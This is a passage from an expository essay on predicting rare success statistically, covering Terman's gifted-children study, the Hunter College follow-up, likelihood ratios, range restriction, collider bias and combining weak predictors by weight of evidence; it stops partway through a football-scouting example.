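
The figure of 1,528 comes from a study that the Stanford psychologist Lewis Terman began in 1921 to follow highly intelligent California children as they grew up. According to Stanford Magazine's *The Vexing Legacy of Lewis Terman* (2000), his assistants searched elementary schools in Los Angeles, San Francisco and the East Bay and found a core group of 643 children with IQs of at least 135. Terman added subjects from earlier studies, children whom principals had recommended, many siblings, and his own son and daughter. By 1928 he had 856 boys and 672 girls, with an average IQ of 151.

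None of the children Terman's team selected won a Nobel Prize, but two whom it tested and turned away did. William Shockley shared the 1956 physics prize for the transistor, and Luis Alvarez won the 1968 physics prize for work that included the hydrogen bubble chamber, a device for studying elementary particles. Nature (2016) gives Shockley's IQ as 129.

Simonton agrees with the critics. The 1,528 children Terman's test picked included future professors, doctors and lawyers but no unambiguous geniuses, and the test rejected two children who went on to achieve more than any of them. He adds that the most and least successful men in the group had similar IQs. *A Journey into Chaos*, a paper on creativity and the brain, presents the study as perhaps the strongest demonstration that creativity and high intelligence are different things. The study supports that conclusion because it shows that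 a high score is not sufficient for great creative achievement. Whether it also shows that the score is a poor predictor depends on how many geniuses we should expect among the children the test picked and among those it rejected.

Warne, Larsen and Clark (2020), in *Low base rates and a high IQ selection threshold*, simulated how often Terman would have picked one or both of the future laureates from an assumed population of 168,000 candidates. Their model included the imperfect reliability of the IQ scores and a relationship between IQ and winning a Nobel Prize. They found that Terman was unlikely to identify future laureates, mostly because the prize is so rare and his cut-off was so high. They concluded that the changes needed to catch one or both were impractical. For instance, a cut-off of 129 would have admitted Shockley, but on a normal curve about 2.7% of children score that high.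 That is roughly 4,500 of the 168,000, three times as many as Terman followed.

The 1,528 children are 0.9% of the pool of 168,000. If they were fifty times as likely as the pool average to become laureates, about 45% of the pool's future laureates would be in the group and 55% outside it. The chance that two laureates would both be outside would then be 0.55 × 0.55, or 30%, compared with 98% if selection had nothing to do with winning. By this rough calculation, the two rejections strengthen the critics' evidence against a fiftyfold effect to 3.3 to one, from 2.1 to one for the absence of laureates alone. This counts the whole sample as part of the pool. Counting only the 643 children from the school search lowers the ratio to 1.5 to one.

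On either count, the critics have only weak evidence against a very strong effect. That evidence is also fragile. If Shockley had scored six points higher, Terman's group would have included a laureate, and people would now cite the study as a standard example of how well IQ tests work.

Warne and his co-authors built a relationship between IQ and Nobel Prizes into their model, so the simulation can't show that the relationship exists. It shows that Terman's failure is unsurprising even if it does. The shape of the relationship remains in dispute. *A Reappraisal of the Threshold Hypothesis of Creativity and Intelligence* finds almost as many different creativity thresholds as studies. If a higher IQ stopped helping above 120, Terman's misses would be even less surprising, but the critics would be right that his cut-off was pointlessly high.

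Some of the failures may result from the search rather than the trait. Keating (1975) found that Terman identified between 24% and 40% fewer children than his own test norms implied. Schools that test only pupils nominated by teachers have a similar problem. McBee (2016) calculates that under common conditions the nomination stage can easily cause a programme to miss more than 60% of gifted children. A future laureate who had the trait but was never tested would appear to have succeeded without it.

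That can't excuse the two misses, because Shockley and Alvarez did take the test. Julian Stanley, the founder of SMPY, suspected that a test of quantitative reasoning would have caught them both. He may have been right, but quantitative reasoning is a different trait from the one Terman measured. The idea of using it came from these two cases, so they can't also confirm it, and Stanley needed a new study.

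The Terman data are much more informative about ordinary success. Two-thirds of the group, about 1,000 people, earned bachelor's degrees. That was ten times the national rate, so a useless predictor would have picked out only about 100 future graduates. Chance can't explain that gap, but other factors could explain part of it. The children came mostly from middle-class homes, and the sociologist Pitirim Sorokin argued that a random group from similar families would have done about as well. Terman also wrote letters of recommendation and helped several of his subjects get into Stanford. (SMPY's participants had help too, as Erik Hoel stresses in The Intrinsic Perspective's *IQ discourse is increasingly unhinged*.) Such help can exaggerate how well a score predicts degrees, but it can't explain an absence of Nobel Prizes, since it should have made them more likely.

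### The Hunter College graduates

Hunter College Elementary School in New York selects very young children by IQ test. *Genius Revisited* (1993), by Rena Subotnik and three co-authors, followed up pupils who attended from 1948 to 1960, whose childhood IQs averaged 157. Of about 600 former pupils, 210 returned questionnaires. More than 80% of those respondents had at least a master's degree, but the book reports "no superstars" and raises the possibility that the school had dulled its pupils' ambition.

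The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *Genius Revisited Revisited* that there is nothing to explain. His first argument is that the sample is too small. He puts the rate of Nobel Prizes in science at about one per million Americans, so even one laureate among 600 pupils would be more than 1,600 times the normal rate. Even if the school could expect one laureate per 600 pupils, the chance of none would be (1 − 1/600)^600, or 37%. For that chance to fall below 5%, the expected number of laureates must be at least three.

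Three laureates in 600 is a rate of 1 in 200, or 5,000 times Gwern's base rate of one in a million. That base rate is only a guess, but even if the true figure were 1 in 100,000, the multiplier would have to be 500 before the absence of laureates became surprising. With a multiplier of 50 and Gwern's base rate, the expected number of laureates in 600 is 0.03, so we learn practically nothing from seeing none.

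Second, he argues that regression to the mean made the pupils less exceptional as adults than as kindergartners. He assumes a correlation of 0.5 between IQ at five and adult IQ, and an average IQ of 110 in the population the pupils came from. Their expected adult average is then 110 + 0.5 × (157 − 110), or about 133. On that estimate, only about 32 of the 600 would have adult IQs above 157.

Both inputs to this second argument are open to dispute. The figure of 110 rests on a contested claim about the average IQ of Jewish Americans, who made up most of the sample, but using 100 instead would lower the expected adult average further, to 128. The correlation matters more, because at 0.8 the expected adult average would be about 146 even with a population average of 100. Gwern cites studies that put the correlation at 0.5 to 0.6 for five-year-olds, and the psychologist David Lohman estimated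 that only about a quarter of four-year-olds who score 130 or above would do so again at 17.

The second argument supports adult intelligence as a predictor, but it relies on the premise that a kindergarten test measures adult intelligence badly. A school choosing among five-year-olds has only the kindergarten test, so for that school the weak correlation is one of the predictor's flaws.

### What distorts an estimated likelihood ratio

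Gwern also compares the elementary school with Hunter College High School, which tests most of its pupils at about eleven, when scores are more stable. He counts the alumni with Wikipedia entries and concludes that high-school graduates are about eight times as likely to have one. He takes this as support for his account, because he also calculates that about eight times as many of them would still have an IQ above 157 as adults. (That calculation assumes that the two schools' pupils had the same average score at entry, for which he found no data.)

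The eightfold figure appears to come from comparing 96 high-school alumni with three elementary-school alumni, then adjusting for the high school being about four times as large. Gwern later learned of two more elementary-school alumni, which lowers the ratio to a little under five. A count of five is compatible with a long-run average anywhere from about 1.6 to 11.7, so the true ratio could be anything from 2 to 15. The data therefore can't confirm a prediction of eight, because they are equally compatible with a prediction of three or twelve.

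The count may also include an alumnus of both schools only under the high school, because, as Gwern notes, most of the Wikipedia entries don't mention an elementary school.

Larger errors can arise when people record a trait after they know the outcome. Catharine Cox, a graduate student of Terman's, had raters estimate the childhood IQs of 301 historical figures from their biographies. Terman had already used this method to estimate the scientist Francis Galton's IQ at near 200, partly because of a letter Galton wrote at age four about his reading and arithmetic. Biographers rarely preserve such letters from children who don't become famous. Simonton also points out that Cox's estimates often reflected early skill in the field where the person later became famous, which isn't what an IQ test measures.

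Suppose 30% of children are unusually persistent, and persistence has no effect on success. The likelihood ratio is 30/30, or 1. Now suppose biographers describe half of the achievers who lacked persistence as persistent. The apparent sensitivity rises to 30% plus half of 70%, or 65%, and the likelihood ratio rises to 65/30, or about 2.2, so a useless trait seems to more than double the odds of success. Researchers can guard against this by using records made before anyone knew the outcome, or at least raters who don't know it. Even test scores can change in the retelling. Nature gives Shockley's score as 129, but other accounts give 125 or a figure in the mid-130s, and the highest of these could have been enough for Terman's core group.

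Uncounted failures distort the likelihood ratio when one group is missing a larger share of them than the other. If half of the 388 squad members who failed to turn professional were missing from the records, the false positive rate would appear to be 2.0% instead of 3.9%, and the likelihood ratio would double from about 15 to about 30. Losing half of the failures from each group would leave the ratio almost unchanged.

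Surveys can miss failures this way, because people who have done well may be more likely to reply. Hunter's researchers had only the parents' old addresses, which they checked against the Manhattan phone book, and just 35% of the former pupils took part. Over 80% of those who did had a master's degree. Even if none of the other 390 had one, the share for all 600 would be 28%. Gwern puts the rate in the general population at under 7%, so the pupils would still have been at least four times as likely to earn one.

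### Reporting the uncertainty

An estimated likelihood ratio needs an interval, a range of true values that fit the data reasonably well. Using the cells of the table from the first section, the standard error of the ratio's natural logarithm is approximately

√(1/*a* − 1/(*a* + *c*) + 1/*b* − 1/(*b* + *d*)).

For the football squad, *a* is 12, *b* is 388, *c* is 8 and *d* is 9,592, so the standard error of the log likelihood ratio is 0.19. The likelihood ratio is 15, and dividing and multiplying it by exp(1.96 × 0.19), or 1.45, gives a 95% interval of about 11 to 22. Multiplying the base-rate odds of 1 to 499 by these limits gives a squad member a 2.1% to 4.3% chance of turning professional. The uncertainty is somewhat wider than this, because the base rate also depends on only 20 professionals.

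Those 20 professionals account for 93% of the variance in the formula, and the 9,980 other players for 7%, so adding thousands more failures would barely narrow the interval. A region a quarter of the size, with 5 professionals and the same proportions, would have an interval of 7 to 32. In a study of a rare outcome, the number of people who reached the outcome is therefore a better guide to precision than the number who took part.

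The formula fails when *a* is zero, as it is for Terman. He selected neither of the two known laureates in his pool, so the estimated sensitivity is 0 out of 2 and the estimated likelihood ratio is 0. Taken literally, that ratio means a child he selected had no chance of a Nobel Prize. An upper limit is more sensible. If the true sensitivity were 78%, the chance of missing both laureates would be 0.22 × 0.22, or about 5%. Dividing 78% by the 0.9% of the pool that Terman selected gives a ratio of about 85. His two misses are therefore compatible with any likelihood ratio from 0 to about 85, so the trait could be a useless predictor or an excellent one.

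When a study reports only a group with no successes, Gwern's threshold of three gives a quick upper limit on the group's success rate, which is three divided by the group's size. For Terman's 1,528 children, that limit is about 1 in 500, or roughly 200 times the illustrative base rate of 1 in 100,000. But a group that makes up 0.9% of its pool can't have more than 110 times the pool's average rate, even if it contains every future success. At that base rate, the absence of laureates in Terman's group could not have ruled out any possible multiplier at the 5% level, including that of a perfect predictor.

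## Learning from samples that contain only successful people

Terman chose children by a trait and waited to see what they would achieve. Many studies and popular books about success instead start with people who have already succeeded and look for what they share. This is much quicker when the outcome is rare, but it leaves out everyone who failed, and calculating a likelihood ratio requires knowing how common the trait is among them too.

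### The missing column

Someone who interviewed only the region's 20 professional footballers would learn that 12 of them had been in the squad, a sensitivity of 60%. They couldn't calculate the likelihood ratio, because that also requires the false positive rate, which is the share of other players who had been in the squad. If that share was 3.9%, as in the example, the ratio is 15. If it was 60%, the ratio is 1, and a squad place doesn't help predict who turns professional. If it was 90%, the ratio is 0.67, and players in the squad were less likely than others to turn professional.

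An outside figure can sometimes stand in for the missing false positive rate. When the outcome is rare, the trait's share of the whole population is close to that rate, as it was with HLA-B27. The coaches' records show that 4% of all players were in the squad, and 60/4 is again 15. The outside figure has to use the same definition of the trait, though, so biographers' judgements of who was persistent can't be compared with teachers'.

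Another approach is to compare great achievers with lesser ones. Kell and Wai (2019), in *Right-Tail Range Restriction*, report that members of the US Senate were twice as likely as members of the House of Representatives to have attended a college with very high admission test scores. This likelihood ratio of 2 compares senators only with representatives. Finding out whether attending such a college makes a political career more likely requires a comparison with people who never entered Congress.

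Range restriction and collider bias can also distort comparisons among achievers. Range restriction weakens a real relationship, while collider bias can create a false one or reverse a real one.

### Range restriction

*Range restriction* is the weakening of a correlation in a sample whose members differ little on the predictor. Suppose a trait and an outcome each have an SD of 1 in the population and correlate 0.5. In the earlier equation for achievement, the trait then contributes an SD of 0.5 to the outcome, and everything else contributes √(1 − 0.5²), or 0.866. Among the top 1% on the trait, the trait's SD is only about 0.3. An extra unit of the trait still adds half a unit to the outcome, but the trait now contributes an SD of only 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.15, while everything else still contributes 0.866. The outcome's SD is therefore √(0.15² + 0.866²), or 0.879, and the correlation falls to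 0.15/0.879, or 0.17.

If *R* is the correlation in the population, *r* the correlation in the sample, and *u* the trait's SD in the sample divided by its SD in the population, the same steps give

*r* = *Ru* / √(1 − *R*² + *R*²*u*²).

Solving for *R* gives the standard correction, which Revelle, in *Correct correlations for restriction of range*, calls Thorndike's Case 2:

*R* = (*r*/*u*) / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²/*u*²).

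Putting in 0.17 and 0.3 returns 0.5.

The weaker correlation is much harder to detect. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a real correlation, a study needs about 29 people when the correlation is 0.5 and about 270 when it is 0.17. The correction can't make up for a small sample, because it magnifies the error along with the estimate. With 100 people and an observed correlation of 0.17, the 95% interval runs from −0.03 to 0.36 before correction and from −0.09 to 0.78 after.

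Selecting people on the outcome also weakens the correlation. Dunbar and Linn (1991), in *Range Restriction Adjustments in the Prediction of Military Job Performance*, generated 5,000 pairs of scores with a correlation of 0.60. The correlation was 0.398 among pairs in the top half on the predictor and 0.412 among pairs in the top half on the outcome. Correcting for range restriction raised the 0.398 to 0.577, close to the original 0.60.

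Range restriction can also make the better of two predictors look like the worse one. In another of Dunbar and Linn's examples, an organisation selects people on a test that correlates 0.50 with performance and ignores a second test that correlates 0.45.

| Share selected on the first test | Correlation of the first test with performance | Correlation of the second test |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.50 | 0.45 |
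| Top 70% | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Top 30% | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| Top 5% | 0.21 | 0.30 |

The first test looks worse because the organisation has already used it to select people. Anyone who compared the two tests among those people might drop the better one.

A related problem arises when records begin only after people become good. Vaci, Gula and Bilalić (2014), in *Restricting range restricts conclusions*, compared two chess databases of about 120,000 players each. The German federation records all its members from the start, but the international federation long recorded only strong players. The youngest players in the international data already have a rating of about 1900, well above average, and improve slowly, whereas those in the German data enter as novices and improve fast. The international database also omits people who gave up before becoming strong, so it can't show how they differed from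 those who went on.

### Why height hardly matters in professional basketball

Height is an excellent predictor of becoming a professional basketball player. If American men average 5 feet 9 with an SD of 3 inches, only about 1 in 2,300 reaches the NBA average of 6 feet 7, compared with roughly half of the players. The likelihood ratio for being at least 6 feet 7 is then around 1,000. (The normal curve is only a rough guide so far from the mean.)

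Among NBA players, height hardly predicts performance. Huber, Cohen and Staub, in *A 'compensatory selection' effect with standardized tests* (2022), looked at 540 players from the 2018 season and found no significant correlation between height and either points scored or Win Shares, a measure of a player's overall contribution. The same was true among guards, forwards and centers separately, so differences between positions don't explain the result.

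Kell and Wai cite similar findings about basketball as an example of range restriction. Huber and colleagues disagree, and the players' heights support their view. The 540 players ranged from 5 feet 9 to 7 feet 3. A normal distribution with an SD of 3 inches would produce about the same 18-inch range in a sample of that size, so players' heights vary about as much as other men's. The ratio of the two SDs, *u*, is therefore close to 1, and correcting for range restriction would change little.

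Their explanation is that short players have to compensate. A man of 5 feet 9 reaches the NBA only if he is exceptional at nearly everything else, while a man of 7 feet 3 can get there with more ordinary skills. Taller NBA players therefore tend to be less skilled, which roughly cancels out the advantage of their height.

### Collider bias in a group of 25

In *Jumping to Conclusions*, the computer scientist Allen Downey describes a similar pattern on his college volleyball team, where the shorter players consistently jumped higher. He wondered whether short legs had a mechanical advantage. They don't, but people who are neither tall nor good at jumping rarely play competitive volleyball, so the short players on a team tend to be good jumpers.

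For example, in an invented dataset, 25 people each have a height score and a jumping score from 1 to 5, with one person for each combination, so the two scores are unrelated. A team takes the six people whose scores add up to at least 8.

| Height score | Jumping scores, everyone | Average | Jumping scores, team | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | None | – |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | None | – |
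| 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 4, 5 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 3, 4, 5 | 4 |

The correlation between height and jumping is 0 in the whole group and −0.5 on the team. Height did not affect jumping, and the correlation appears on the team only because selection left out the people who would have hidden it. This is *collider bias*, a false association that comes from selecting people on something that two variables both influence. The name comes from causal diagrams, where the arrows from height and jumping collide at "on the team". It is also called Berkson's paradox, after the medical statistician Joseph Berkson, who described it in 1946.

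In Downey's simplified version of Berkson's example about hospital patients, 1% of a million people have diabetes, 3% have an inflamed gall bladder, and the two conditions are unrelated. Each condition gives a person a 5% chance of entering the hospital sample, while people with neither have a 1% chance. In that sample, 5.7% of people with diabetes have an inflamed gall bladder, compared with 13.4% of people without diabetes. A doctor who saw only the hospital's records might conclude that diabetes protects against gall bladder inflammation.

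The size of the effect depends on the selection rule, and quite different rules can turn a strong positive correlation into a negative one. *Berkson Goes to College* (Downey, 2021) shows this with the real SAT scores of about 1,400 Americans and some imaginary colleges. Mathematics and verbal scores correlate 0.73 among all the test takers. Among those with a total of at least 1200, the correlation is about zero, and above 1320 it is −0.33. At a college whose students all scored between 1200 and 1300, because better applicants went elsewhere, it is −0.84. At a college that admits anyone with at least 720 on *either* test, it is −0.38.

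### When selection can reverse a sign

For normally distributed variables, one formula covers range restriction and collider bias together. Let *X* be the trait, *Y* the outcome and *S* the score that decides who enters the sample, each with an SD of 1 in the population. Suppose that selection removes a fraction *k* of the variance of *S*. This fraction is 0.64 if the top half get in, 0.83 for the top 10% and 0.90 for the top 1%. The covariance of *X* and *Y* in the sample, which has the same sign as their correlation, is then

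*r*(*X*,*Y*) − *k* × *r*(*X*,*S*) × *r*(*Y*,*S*),

where each *r* is a correlation in the population.

If selection depends on the outcome alone, *S* is the same as *Y*. The formula becomes *r*(*X*,*Y*) × (1 − *k*), which is smaller than *r*(*X*,*Y*) but has the same sign. Selection on the trait alone gives the same result. If *S* depends on both, the second term can be larger than the first, which reverses the sign. If the trait is unrelated to the outcome, the first term is zero, so any selection that favours both makes the trait look harmful.

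The formula shows that basketball teams needn't be making a mistake. Suppose that height correlates 0.4 with playing ability among all men, and that teams take the best 1 in 10,000 according to a forecast that correlates 0.8 with ability. Even if the forecast gives height the right weight, height and ability will correlate only about 0.04 among the players. A sample of 540 players would be too small to distinguish that from zero. The players' heights would still have 87% of the spread among all men.

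### Admissions tests

Critics of the GRE, an American test for applicants to graduate school, point to successful scientists who had low scores, and to studies of admitted students in which scores hardly predict who finishes a degree. Small (2017), in *Range restriction, admissions criteria, and correlation studies of standardized tests*, uses simulations to argue that if success depends on several qualities, a fair number of successful people should have low scores. He also finds that the correlations among admitted students depend as much on how a department chose them as on what makes students succeed.

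Huber and colleagues go further and argue that a zero correlation among admitted students is evidence *for* the test. They simulated ten million applicants, each with four qualities that mattered equally for finishing a degree. Committees saw a test score, grades, letters and a personal statement, and admitted the 10% of applicants with the highest total. If committees had admitted everyone, 33.4% would have finished.

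| The test | Link with finishing, all applicants | Link with finishing, accepted students | Share who finish, test used | Share who finish, test ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worthless | None | Negative | 52.0% | 55.1% |
| Valid | Strong | Weaker | 60% | 55.1% |
| Valid, but given 30% too much weight | Strong | Almost none | 60% | 55.1% |
| Valid, and related to the other measures | Strong | None | 62.8% | 60.8% |

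If a test is worthless, its scores will be negatively linked to completion among admitted students, because those who got in on their scores tend to be weaker in the qualities that matter. A link of zero therefore suggests that the test has some value. In the last row, dropping a test that appeared useless would have lowered the completion rate by two percentage points.

The argument is right about the direction of the correlation, and the formula above gives the same result, but it is a weaker guide to real data. Huber and colleagues stress that a worthless test would show a negative link even if committees rejected only 5% of applicants. But they calculate their correlations from the average completion rate at each test percentile, which removes most of the differences between individuals. Suppose a worthless test correlates 0.5 with the committee's total, and the total correlates 0.4 with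 success. Among individual students, the correlation between test and success would be about −0.20 if committees accepted the top 10%, and only −0.04 if they rejected the bottom 5%. A study would need about 200 students to detect the −0.20 reliably, but about 5,000 to detect the −0.04. With fewer students, a correlation near zero is compatible with a worthless test.

Huber and colleagues acknowledge a second difficulty. Universities with more money tend to admit students with higher scores and support them better, so pooling rich and poor universities could produce a zero or positive correlation even for a worthless test.

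This kind of selection can be corrected for if the selection score is on record, although they write that they know of no way to do so. Dunbar and Linn selected the top half on a third variable that correlated with both the predictor and the outcome, which lowered the correlation between those two from 0.60 to 0.414. A formula that accounted for the third variable brought it back to 0.590, while the ordinary correction reached only 0.540. In practice, committees rarely record a single score that explains their decisions.

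### Did the best adults start out worse?

A dispute about these effects followed the Science review that found international juniors to have far better odds than other athletes of becoming senior internationals. In the same review, Güllich and colleagues report that among top adults the relationship runs the other way, with better peak performance going with *lower* early performance. They give three comparisons:

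| Field | Best adults | Adults just below them | Difference in early performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sport | 508 world-class athletes | 420 national-class athletes | World-class athletes had lower results in their early years |
| Science | 330 Nobel laureates in physics and chemistry | 1,595 nominees who had not won | Laureates ranked lower by citations in the early part of the 28 years before the award or nomination |
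| Chess | 15 players ranked in the world's top 3 | 9 players ranked 4th to 10th | The top 3 had ratings 62 points lower at 14, but 48 points higher at their peak |

Güllich and colleagues considered whether this could be a statistical artefact of range restriction or regression to the mean. They rejected both because neither would explain a negative relationship, or why practice in other disciplines goes with worse results among juniors but better results among top adults. They are right that these two artefacts only weaken a relationship, but collider bias, which they don't mention in their discussion of artefacts, can reverse one.

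Critics soon argued that studying only elite performers can distort the relationship between early and adult performance. Michel Nivard, quoted in *Selektions bias*, a post on the Danish blog Punditokraterne, argued that the two can be positively related in the population and negatively related among the elite. The negative slope, he wrote, "is the mechanical consequence of selection". The computer scientist Alex Dimakis also raised Berkson's paradox, along with the simpler point that children who are not early stars vastly outnumber those who are. A 2026 preprint, *Studying the Best Can Mislead*, supports the selection argument with simulations and with data that follow chess players and athletes over time. It finds that selection alone can weaken or reverse a predictor, and that the result depends strongly on who remains in the sample and how narrowly researchers define the elite.

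All three comparisons, at least on paper, sort people by what they achieved as adults and then look back at their youth. A reader's comment on the newsletter The Common Reader explains the reversal by saying that entry to the elite sample depended on both early and adult performance. Another reader suggests that the team should have started with elite adults and looked back, and the first agrees that this would have avoided the problem. Since the comparisons already work that way, the objection needs another step to explain the reversal.

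Selecting people on adult performance alone can't change how well the people at a given adult level did when they were young. If average early performance rises with adult performance in the whole population, it will also rise from national class to world class. For a reversal in the normal model, early performance must have its own influence on who enters the sample. The influence can be very small, however. Suppose that early and adult performance correlate 0.4 in the population:

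| Who is in the sample | Correlation of early and adult performance |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.40 |
| Top 1% on adult performance | 0.13 |
| Top 1% on adult performance plus a quarter of early performance | −0.36 |
| Top 1% on adult performance plus early performance | −0.63 |

Severe selection on adult performance removes most of the positive correlation between early and adult performance, so giving early performance even a small weight in the selection can make the correlation negative. In this example, that happens once early performance has about one-twentieth of the weight of adult performance.

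The results also depend on the assumption of a normal model. Suppose that adult performance is the sum of early ability, which is normal with an SD of 1, and later luck with fat tails (a *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom). People with adult scores of 2, 3, 5 and 8 then have an average early ability of 0.83, 1.00, 0.83 and 0.52. The average rises and then falls, instead of levelling off as in the earlier model of Swedish earners, yet more early ability always improves a person's chance of passing any adult level. So researchers who select on adult performance alone can find a negative relationship among the very best even when early ability always helps.

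The three comparisons are not equally exposed to these problems. The athletes come from a meta-analysis of many samples. If some researchers found their national-class athletes through squads or academies that recruited on junior results, those samples would include too many former junior stars. Funding could have a similar effect if it kept former junior stars in a sport after equally good adults with no junior record had left. Whether this happened depends on how each original study recruited its athletes.

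The comparison of scientists is probably more exposed to this problem. Nominators choose people whose work they know, and a scientist's reputation depends on early papers as well as recent ones, so a nominee who never wins may owe the nomination partly to a brilliant start. Scientific impact also has a very long tail, so the model with fat-tailed luck may fit it better than the normal one. "Early" here means up to 28 years before the prize or nomination, when many of these people were already working scientists, so the result has little bearing on how to choose schoolchildren.

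Collider bias is least likely in the chess comparison, because public rankings identify everyone who reached the top ten. But the comparison includes only 24 players. If their ratings at 14 had an SD of 120 points, the standard error of the difference would be about 51 points, and chance alone would produce a gap of 62 or more about one time in five. The players' ages also complicate the comparison, since those who turned 14 in the 1980s had no strong computer programs to train with. The review cites Viswanathan Anand as a chess player who was unremarkable when young, but a commenter on The Common Reader points out that he played for India's senior team at 15 and was national champion at 16.

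The review also treats agreement between measures and between fields as a sign that the pattern is robust. World-class athletes progressed more slowly, practised their main sport less and practised other sports more. But Güllich and colleagues report that these measures are closely correlated, so a bias that made slow progress look helpful would also make less practice in the main sport and more practice in other sports look helpful. Studies of athletes and scientists can also have the same bias if they use the same design.

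### What a negative relationship would mean for prediction

Even if the relationship among top adults is real, early success can still be a strong predictor of becoming one of the best. In an invented population of 100,000 children, 1,000 are early stars:

| | World-class adult | National-class adult | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early star | 20 | 180 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Not an early star | 30 | 120 | 98,850 | 99,000 |
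| Total | 50 | 300 | 99,650 | 100,000 |

Of the world-class adults, 40% had been early stars, compared with 60% of the national-class adults. Someone who studied only these 350 adults would find that early success is evidence against being world-class, with a likelihood ratio of 0.67. But 2% of the early stars became world-class, compared with 0.03% of the other children, so the stars were 66 times as likely to reach that level. Both results are correct. The 0.67 helps someone who already knows that an adult is at least national-class and wants to guess which level they reached, while a coach choosing among children needs the 66.

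Güllich and colleagues nevertheless advise training programmes that "early top performance is not a sensible selection criterion". They recommend looking for children whose early performance is above average but not at the top, and who also practise other disciplines. This advice doesn't follow from comparisons among adults. Suppose all 30 world-class adults who had not been early stars came from the next 9,000 children in the early rankings. Those children's success rate would be 0.33%, a sixth of the stars' rate.

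A direct test would follow everyone in a junior ranking and check whether the chance of reaching the top is lower for the very highest-ranked. The track and field data described earlier come close to this. Top-50 juniors were 2.9 times as likely to succeed as those ranked 51st to 100th, so for that outcome, at least, a higher early ranking was still an advantage among the world's hundred best juniors.

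## Combining several weak predictors

Besides an athlete's junior ranking, a coach may know the athlete's height, training history and a scout's opinion. Each is weak evidence by itself, and predicting a rare outcome takes a lot of evidence. Together they can be strong evidence, but only if they contain different information.

### Multiplying likelihood ratios

Suppose 1 person in 10,000 reaches an outcome. Half of the people who reach it have a certain trait, compared with 5% of everyone else, so the trait's likelihood ratio is 10. Multiplying the base-rate odds of 1 to 9,999 by 10 gives someone with the trait a probability of only about 0.1%. Raising that to 50% would take a ratio of about 10,000, and hardly any single trait is that strong. Even being 6 feet 7 has a ratio of only around 1,000 for professional basketball.

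Now suppose there are three such traits, and they are independent among people with the outcome and also among people without it. In each group, in other words, having one trait makes the others neither more nor less common. The ratios then multiply, because the odds after the first trait are the starting odds for the second. Three ratios of 10 make 1,000, and odds of 1,000 to 9,999 are a probability of 9%. In ten million people, the counts would be:

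| Traits the person has | With the outcome | Without it | Combined ratio | Chance of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 125 | 1,250 | 1,000 | 9.1% |
| Two | 375 | 71,243 | 53 | 0.52% |
| One | 375 | 1,353,615 | 2.8 | 0.028% |
| None | 125 | 8,572,893 | 0.15 | 0.0015% |

Two traits give 53 instead of 100 because the absence of the third also counts, with a ratio of 50/95, or 0.53. Leaving out the ratios for missing traits overestimates a person's chances. In the table, 875 of the 1,000 people who reach the outcome lack at least one of the traits.

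If the three traits instead always occur together, the second and third add no information. The combined ratio is still 10, and the probability is still 0.1%. The probability for someone with all three traits can therefore be 9% or 0.1%, depending on how the traits overlap.

### Weight of evidence

Multiplication becomes addition on a logarithmic scale. The statistician I. J. Good used the term *weight of evidence* for the logarithm of the factor by which evidence multiplies the odds. For a trait, that factor is the likelihood ratio. In *Weight of Evidence*, Good states that adding the weight of evidence to the initial log-odds gives the final log-odds.

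Turing's unit was the *deciban*, which is ten times the base-10 logarithm. A ratio of 10 is worth 10 decibans, a ratio of 2 about 3, and a ratio of 5/4 about 1, which Good thought was roughly the smallest weight that human judgment can perceive. Ratios below 1 have negative weights. (Arbital's *Bayes' rule* uses bits instead, and one bit doubles the odds.)

A base rate of 1 in 10,000 is −40 decibans, and even odds are 0. Three independent traits worth 10 decibans each bring the total to −10, which is odds of 1 to 10, or the 9% in the table. A fourth would bring it to even odds. If each trait only doubled the odds, a person would need fourteen of them to reach even odds.

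Good's example of weak evidence is a die that is either fair or loaded to land on six a third of the time. Each six doubles the odds that it is loaded, and any other number multiplies them by 4/5. If the die is loaded, the average gain is about 0.36 decibans a throw, so it would take about 112 throws to gain 40 decibans.

Weak evidence also often favours the wrong conclusion. *The accumulation of imprecise weights of evidence* (Good, 2003) discusses Turing's finding that when the weight of evidence is normally distributed, its standard deviation in decibans is about three times the square root of its average. Evidence that favours the truth by 10 decibans on average therefore has a standard deviation of about 9 decibans, and will favour the wrong conclusion about one time in seven.

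Occasionally a single fact can outweigh a very low base rate. The lawyer Alan Dershowitz argued that courts should not admit evidence that a husband had battered his wife, because batterers seldom murder their wives. Good replied that Dershowitz had overlooked a second fact, that somebody had murdered the wife. Using Dershowitz's own statistics, Good estimated odds of about 10 to 1 that a husband who had battered her about once a year was guilty, before considering any other evidence. The murder is strong evidence because it is certain to have happened if the husband is guilty and very unlikely otherwise.

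### Overlap and double counting

Good's general formula for two pieces of evidence doesn't assume independence. For two traits, it is

weight of both = weight of the first + weight of the second *given the first*.

If the traits are independent, we can replace the last term with the second trait's ordinary weight. If the second trait only repeats the first, the last term is zero. Good's legal example is a juror who counts the fact that the accused is on trial as evidence of guilt. The evidence presented at trial overlaps with the reasons for the prosecution, so the juror would be using the same evidence twice.

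Independence in only one of the two groups is not enough. Here are two traits that each have a sensitivity of 50% and a false positive rate of 5%:

| How the traits overlap | Share with both, among people with the outcome | Share with both, among people without it | Ratio for having both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent in both groups | 25% | 0.25% | 100 |
| Always together in both groups | 50% | 5% | 10 |
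| Overlapping only among people without the outcome | 25% | 2.5% | 10 |
| Always together, but only among people with the outcome | 50% | 0.25% | 200 |

A combination of traits is a weaker predictor if the traits tend to occur together in people without the outcome, and a stronger one if they tend to occur together in people with it. The first tendency is easier to check because, when the outcome is rare, it can be roughly estimated from a survey of the general population, while the second requires data on people who had the outcome.

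### Estimating what a second trait adds

The most direct method is to calculate the second trait's ratio among people who already have the first. Suppose a club scout has recommended 400 of the region's 10,000 footballers. Like the 400 squad members, they include 12 future professionals and 388 others, so a recommendation also has a likelihood ratio of about 15. The two groups overlap like this:

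| | Turned professional | Did not | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squad and recommendation | 9 | 60 | 13% |
| Squad only | 3 | 328 | 0.9% |
| Recommendation only | 3 | 328 | 0.9% |
| Neither | 5 | 9,264 | 0.05% |

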